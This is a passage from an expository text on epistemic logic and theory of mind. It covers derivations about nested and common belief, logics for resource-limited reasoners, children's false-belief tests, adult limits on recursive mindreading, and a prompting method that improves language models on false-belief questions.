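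Lederman objects that the results meant to show the importance of common p-belief rely on common certainty about other matters, such as what the players can win. Our calculation for Ann's e-mail also relied on common certainty, since it assumed that Ann and Bob are certain of the figure 0.99, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. If we assume common certainty about the margin in the sailboat example, a similar chain shows that the players don't have common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. This is a good objection to common p-belief as an account of what is public. It doesn't affect the conclusion that Ann gives at least 0.90 to Bob's ignorance, because that conclusion uses only her own probabilities.

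### Believing that something is common knowledge

Whether something is common knowledge depends on both Ann and Bob. What Ann believes about Bob depends only on how she sees the situation. We can therefore replace the two public premises with premises about her beliefs:

1. B_a C ¬s (premise)
2. B_a C(¬s → ¬K_b p) (premise)
3. (C ¬s ∧ C(¬s → ¬K_b p)) → C ¬K_b p (theorem)
4. B_a C ¬K_b p (lines 1 to 3, necessitation and distribution)
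5. B_a ¬K_b p (line 4, since common knowledge is true)
6. B_a K_b K_a ¬K_b p (line 4, unfolding C)

By unfolding C further we can derive nested beliefs of Ann's to any depth. All of them can be false, as in the following model of the hidden camera:

- At w, the actual world, p is true and Bob has seen the letter on his screen.
- At v1, p is true and Bob has not seen the letter.
- At v2, p is false and Bob has not seen the letter.

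Bob knows when he is at w, but can't tell v1 from v2. At w, Ann believes that she is at v1, though her knowledge doesn't rule out w. At v1 and v2, Ann knows which world she is in. From v1 we can reach only v1 and v2, and at both Bob hasn't seen the letter and doesn't know p. So both public premises are true at v1, and Ann believes both at w. But at w, ¬s is false and Bob knows what the letter says.

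This model isn't possible in every system that combines knowledge and belief. In Kraus and Lehmann's system, which has S5 for knowledge, anything that Ann believes to be common knowledge really is common knowledge:

1. B_a C φ → B_a K_a C φ (since C φ implies K_a C φ)
2. B_a K_a C φ → K_a C φ (nobody wrongly thinks they know something)
3. B_a C φ → C φ (lines 1 and 2, truth axiom)

We derived the principle on line 2 when we discussed the collapse of belief into knowledge. It depends on negative introspection for knowledge, which Ann lacks at w, so Stalnaker's system suits this story better, as it did the prankster story. Alternatively, we can keep S5 and let Ann believe that ¬s is common belief. We can't let her *know* that ¬s is common knowledge, because then ¬s would be common knowledge.

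If Lederman is right that nothing is ever common knowledge, Ann's two premises are always false, but she can still believe them and draw the same conclusions about Bob. If she finds Lederman's argument convincing, she won't believe them, but she can still see that Bob is across the room and infer that he doesn't know what the letter says.

Bob can also reason from Ann's mistake. Because he is watching through the camera, he knows that ¬s is not common knowledge, but he believes that Ann believes it is. He can therefore follow the derivation as Ann would and correctly conclude that she believes he doesn't know what the letter says (B_b B_a ¬K_b p), though he does know.

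## Whether real reasoners form the derived beliefs

The derivations for the letter show what Ann believes if she is an ideal reasoner. People and computer programs have limited time, memory and attention, so they may never form the beliefs we have derived. Experiments can show whether a logic describes the people or programs we apply it to. They can also show that a premise about what other people would work out is false. But they can't show that a derivation is invalid, because that depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

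### Why nesting makes omniscience worse

Most of the logics so far make agents logically omniscient, so they know whatever follows from what they know. Once there are two agents, each also expects omniscience of the other. If φ → ψ is a theorem, applying necessitation and distribution twice gives

K_a K_b φ → K_a K_b ψ.

If Ann knows that Bob knows today's date and the rules of the calendar, she can conclude that he knows the weekday of every date for the next three thousand years, but only if she is an ideal reasoner and believes Bob is one too. If the conclusion is about what Bob believes Cath knows, Ann must also believe that Bob believes Cath is an ideal reasoner, and so on for each person added.

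The conclusion that Bob doesn't know what the letter says is less vulnerable to this problem. Ann only has to apply modus ponens to the two public premises, without assuming anything about how well Bob reasons. Bob's limits can't make the conclusion false either, because he can't work out anything that an ideal reasoner with the same information couldn't.

The risk is greater when Ann infers something from what Bob would have worked out, as in the muddy children puzzle. It is also greater one level up, where Bob can conclude that Ann believes he doesn't know p only if he assumes that she has combined the two premises.

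### Logics for limited agents

One repair is to separate what Ann has actually thought from what follows from it. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, gives each agent a belief base, which is a list of sentences. Ann explicitly believes the sentences on her list. She implicitly believes whatever follows from them and from the common ground, the information that all the agents commonly believe. We will write X_a for her explicit belief and I_a for her implicit belief:

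- X_a φ is true if φ is on Ann's list.
- I_a φ is true if φ holds in every situation that fits both the common ground and all the sentences on her list. A situation here consists of the simple facts and everybody's lists.

Suppose Ann's list contains ¬s ("Bob has not seen the letter"), and the common ground contains ¬s → ¬X_b p. In every situation that fits both, p is missing from Bob's list, so I_a ¬X_b p is true. Ann has everything she needs to conclude that Bob doesn't believe p, but she hasn't drawn that conclusion, so ¬X_b p isn't on her own list and X_a ¬X_b p is false.

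The drawback is that explicit beliefs no longer obey any logic. Even if we move ¬s → ¬X_b p onto Ann's list, it doesn't follow that she explicitly believes ¬X_b p. Implicit beliefs are still as idealised as before. In Lorini's example, adapted to the letter, Ann's list contains p and X_b p, Bob's contains p, and the common ground contains p → e, where e means that Ann will be out this evening. Then I_a I_b e is true although e is on nobody's list.

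Ann's list can include sentences about Bob's list but not about his implicit beliefs. She therefore can't explicitly believe that Bob's information leaves p open, although we often want to say this about him.

#### Levels of effort

Lorini's logic describes Ann before she has drawn any conclusions and after she has drawn all of them. Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* describes the stages in between. It replaces B with a series of operators B_0, B_1, B_2 and so on, numbered by how much effort the agent has put into reasoning. Each level allows one more round of resolution, which derives "φ or ψ" from "φ or χ" and "ψ or not χ".

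Their logic has only one agent, so in the letter example we have to treat "Bob does not know p" as a simple sentence, r. Suppose Ann believes only ¬s and ¬s → r. The second is equivalent to "s or r".

- At level 0, she believes ¬s and believes "s or r", but doesn't believe r.
- At level 1, one round of resolution removes s, and she believes r.

Lakemeyer and Levesque get this result from possible worlds by allowing worlds in which a simple sentence counts as both true and false. At level 0, Ann considers possible a world where r is false and s is both true and false. That world supports both of her beliefs but not r. At level 1, she no longer considers it possible.

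Everything that follows from Ann's initial beliefs appears at some level. At any fixed level, a program can compute her beliefs in time polynomial in the number of sentences she starts with, if each sentence is short. At each level she knows what she believes, but she can't foresee what she will conclude with further thought. At level 0, for example, she believes neither that she will believe r at level 1 nor that she won't. In a 2013 logic, Lakemeyer and Levesque assumed that an agent at level 0 already knows what it could work out at level 8, an assumption they now consider much too strong.

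However, they can't require beliefs to be consistent. If they do, then whenever Ann's initial beliefs imply ψ, she believes at level 0 that she won't believe ¬ψ at level 1. Her level 0 beliefs then indirectly encode ordinary logical consequence, which brings back the computational difficulty that the levels were meant to avoid. Giving up consistency matters for nested beliefs because we used it to get from "Ann believes that Bob does not know" to "Ann does not believe that Bob knows".

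#### Ann's picture of Bob's limits

A logic of limited agents should also let Ann be wrong about Bob's limits. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono 2024) allows this with awareness sets, which Sillari used to model people who stop at some level of nested reasons. An agent knows something explicitly if it follows from the agent's information and the agent is aware of it. Kubono adds a separate set for what Ann believes Bob is aware of. This set can differ from what Bob is aware of, but it can include only things Ann is aware of herself.

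In Kubono's example, two shop owners, whom we'll call Ann and Bob, are each deciding whether to open another shop. Ann has found a wholesaler who charges half the usual price, so it makes sense for both of them to expand. She assumes Bob is aware of the wholesaler too, but he isn't. The Bob she imagines can work out that she will expand, while the real Bob can't. The logic can express both facts because it has a separate operator for each Bob.

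Kubono still calls Ann's attitude to the imagined Bob knowledge, because whatever she knows about him is true of him. But then "Ann knows that Bob knows" no longer implies that the real Bob knows, so it seems clearer to call it belief. Awareness sets contain simple sentences, so Ann still draws every conclusion she can express with the ones she is aware of. The logic therefore doesn't account for limits on her time to reason. Kubono also leaves out common knowledge, so we can't start from the two public premises.

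### Children and false beliefs

The false-belief task, which Arkoudas and Bringsjord simulated with Cara and Dan, is psychologists' standard test of whether a child can attribute a belief to someone else. In the Sally-Anne version, a doll called Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it.

Typically developing children over four usually say "in the basket", and younger ones usually say "in the box". Wellman and colleagues (2001) found this pattern across many countries and versions of the task in a meta-analysis of 178 studies, cited by Braüner (2020) in *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*. Autistic children tend to pass at a later age.

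Braüner formalises the correct answer as a short argument from Sally's point of view:

1. Sally saw the marble in the basket, so she believed that it was there. (Seeing leads to believing.)
2. She didn't see anyone move it, so she doesn't believe that anyone did. (Nobody believes that the marble moved without seeing it move.)
3. She therefore still believes that it is in the basket. (Beliefs persist unless something changes them.)

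Like our second premise about the letter, the principle at step 2 excludes other sources of information, such as somebody telling Sally what happened.

#### Wrong answers by valid steps

The proof uses hybrid logic, which has names for points of view. The formula @_a φ means that φ is true from the point of view of a, which may be another person or the reasoner at another time. One rule lets us temporarily adopt Sally's point of view, reason from it, and return to our own with a conclusion about her. Braüner uses the same rule for the Smarties test, in which a child finds pencils in a sweet tube and must then say what they thought was inside before opening it.

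Children who fail these tests don't answer at random. In a 1985 study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues, the experimenter hid the marble in his pocket on the second trial, and the autistic children who failed then pointed to the pocket. They consistently indicated where the marble really was. Braüner derives this answer by leaving out the move to Sally's point of view. The child saw the marble in the box, has no reason to think that it has moved since, and so believes that it is there. (As stated, the proof has the child see that the marble does not move at the very time when Anne moves it. Adding a moment after the move solves this.)

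Every step in the proof of the wrong answer is valid, so Braüner concludes that the children have misunderstood the task rather than reasoned badly. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that valid reasoning could produce their answer. A child who ignores the word "Sally" and points to the marble gives the same answer without reasoning about beliefs. To tell these explanations apart, we would need evidence about how children interpret the question.

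A correct answer can be ambiguous too. The news site ScienceAlert reports on studies of 580 children aged four to seven in Phoenix, Arizona, which used a similar story about a boy called Maxi and his chocolate. With two boxes, preschoolers usually pick the one where Maxi left the chocolate. When the researchers added a third box, the children were torn over which one he would choose. One explanation is that they know Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is, but don't attribute a particular false belief to him. If they expect an ignorant person to choose wrongly, they will pass the test with two boxes, because only one is wrong, but with three they have to choose between two wrong boxes. If this explanation is right, preschoolers can form a belief like Ann's, that someone doesn't know something, before they can work out what that person believes instead.

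#### One level up

In a harder version of the test, Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble, and the experimenter asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is again the basket, but children usually have to be over six to give it, according to *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016).

Ann's reasoning differs from our reasoning about her in the same way. She has to consider only Bob's mind to believe that he doesn't know what the letter says, while we have to consider her view of his mind to conclude that she believes this.

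Psychologists disagree about why the second ability comes later. Some think children just need more processing capacity, and others think they must acquire a new concept. Braüner and colleagues favour a version of the second view. In their formal proof, Anne reasons about Sally exactly as the child did in the simpler test, so the proof for the simpler test appears inside the new one. This nesting seems compatible with either view. Repeating a familiar argument inside another one could be hard because it takes more memory, or because children first have to see that other people reason about minds too.

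### How many levels adults manage

Some psychologists have claimed that most adults can follow four or five levels of nested mental states, and some as many as eight. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues found a flaw in the tests behind this claim (*Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, 2023). Participants had to judge long statements about what one character realised that another wanted a third to think, and so on, but they could often get the right answer by following only part of the chain. For one nine-level statement, 14 of the 16 shortened versions had the same answer as the full one.

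Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which the characters have more varied beliefs. In one of them, several relatives have different ideas about where a child's drawing is. Participants had to say where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is. They could reread the story while answering. They chose from seven answers, so guessing would be correct 14.3% of the time.

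| Study | Condition | Correct at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 recruited) | Older stories | 80% |
| 1 | New stories | 17% |
| 2 (74 recruited) | New stories, no help | 15% |
| 2 | New stories, with a £10 bonus, encouragement and guidance | 45% |

The guidance was to ask about the innermost belief first and then add one character at a time. Even with this help, most participants answered correctly for both stories only at levels 1 and 2. "Ann believes that Bob does not know" is at level 2, so most adults should be able to follow it. Minculescu, Top and colleagues, who study the logic puzzle "Cheryl's Birthday", also note that people tend to reason up to the second order in strategic games.

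These results leave open whether people can use common knowledge. Wilson and colleagues made their stories hard by giving the characters different information, so participants had to track each change separately. When something is public, the content is the same at every level. Someone who sees that everyone can see the scene, and that this is part of what everyone can see, can answer a level 5 question without working through levels 1 to 4. The induction rule for C uses the same shortcut.

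#### Red hats and faultless computers

If a group fails the muddy children puzzle, we can't tell whether its members reasoned badly or doubted that the others would reason well. They may also have had other motives, such as the spite that led some players in an earlier experiment to sabotage others. *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) avoided these problems by having each of its 249 participants play with three computers. The computers always gave the logically correct answer, and the instructions stressed this. The puzzle used red and white hats instead of mud, and participants knew that at least one hat was red.

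Someone who sees n red hats needs n + 1 steps of reasoning to work out the colour of their own. Participants solved the following shares of the puzzles:

| Steps needed | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 40% |

Bayer and Renou conclude that people can manage two to three steps of reasoning on average, which is more than they had expected and more than the one or two found in most earlier experiments. Their average overstates how well people do when they are new to the puzzle, because nearly half the participants worked through a series of puzzles and did better than those who got only one. Those who repeated the series improved, even if nobody told them which answers were right.

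As we saw, a slow Bob can mislead Ann in the muddy children puzzle, and these figures are a rough guide to how often this might happen. With three muddy children, Ann relies on Bob's second "no" to infer that she is muddy, but if she were clean, he would need two steps to work out that he was muddy. Participants failed about a quarter of two-step puzzles, even though they could trust the computers completely. So even if Ann reasons perfectly, she shouldn't be certain that a real Bob would have worked out the answer.

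Participants did almost as well on four-step puzzles as on three-step ones, and those who solved one kind tended to solve the other. Perhaps they had found a general rule, such as "if I see three red hats and nobody has worked out their colour after three rounds, mine is red". Such a rule gives the right answer without any belief about what one player thinks another player thinks, so a correct answer doesn't prove that someone has formed the nested beliefs in our derivation.

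### Language models

Like young children, language models can mistakenly give an object's true location when asked where a character believes it to be. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested whether making the character's ignorance explicit helps. They first added "[character] does not know that" to every event in a story that the character had missed, and the models answered many more false-belief questions correctly. Their method instead has the model work out what the character does and doesn't know before it answers. Across three sets of false-belief questions and four models, its accuracy was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about conversations that a character had partly missed rose from 52.5% with a plain prompt to 91.5% with the method.

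Most of these models are old, and even the newer ones in the additional tests, such as Qwen3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of the added words is more interesting, because the models had the same difficulty we met in our derivations. The story implied who had missed what, but the models often didn't use this until the character's ignorance was stated as a premise.

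The method helped less with deeper nesting. With it, GPT-3.5 answered 36.5% of third-order questions and 32.7% of fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 31.0% and 26.0% with a plain prompt. Jeon and Lee note that their prompt covers only one character's point of view, so the model may overlook what the other characters know.
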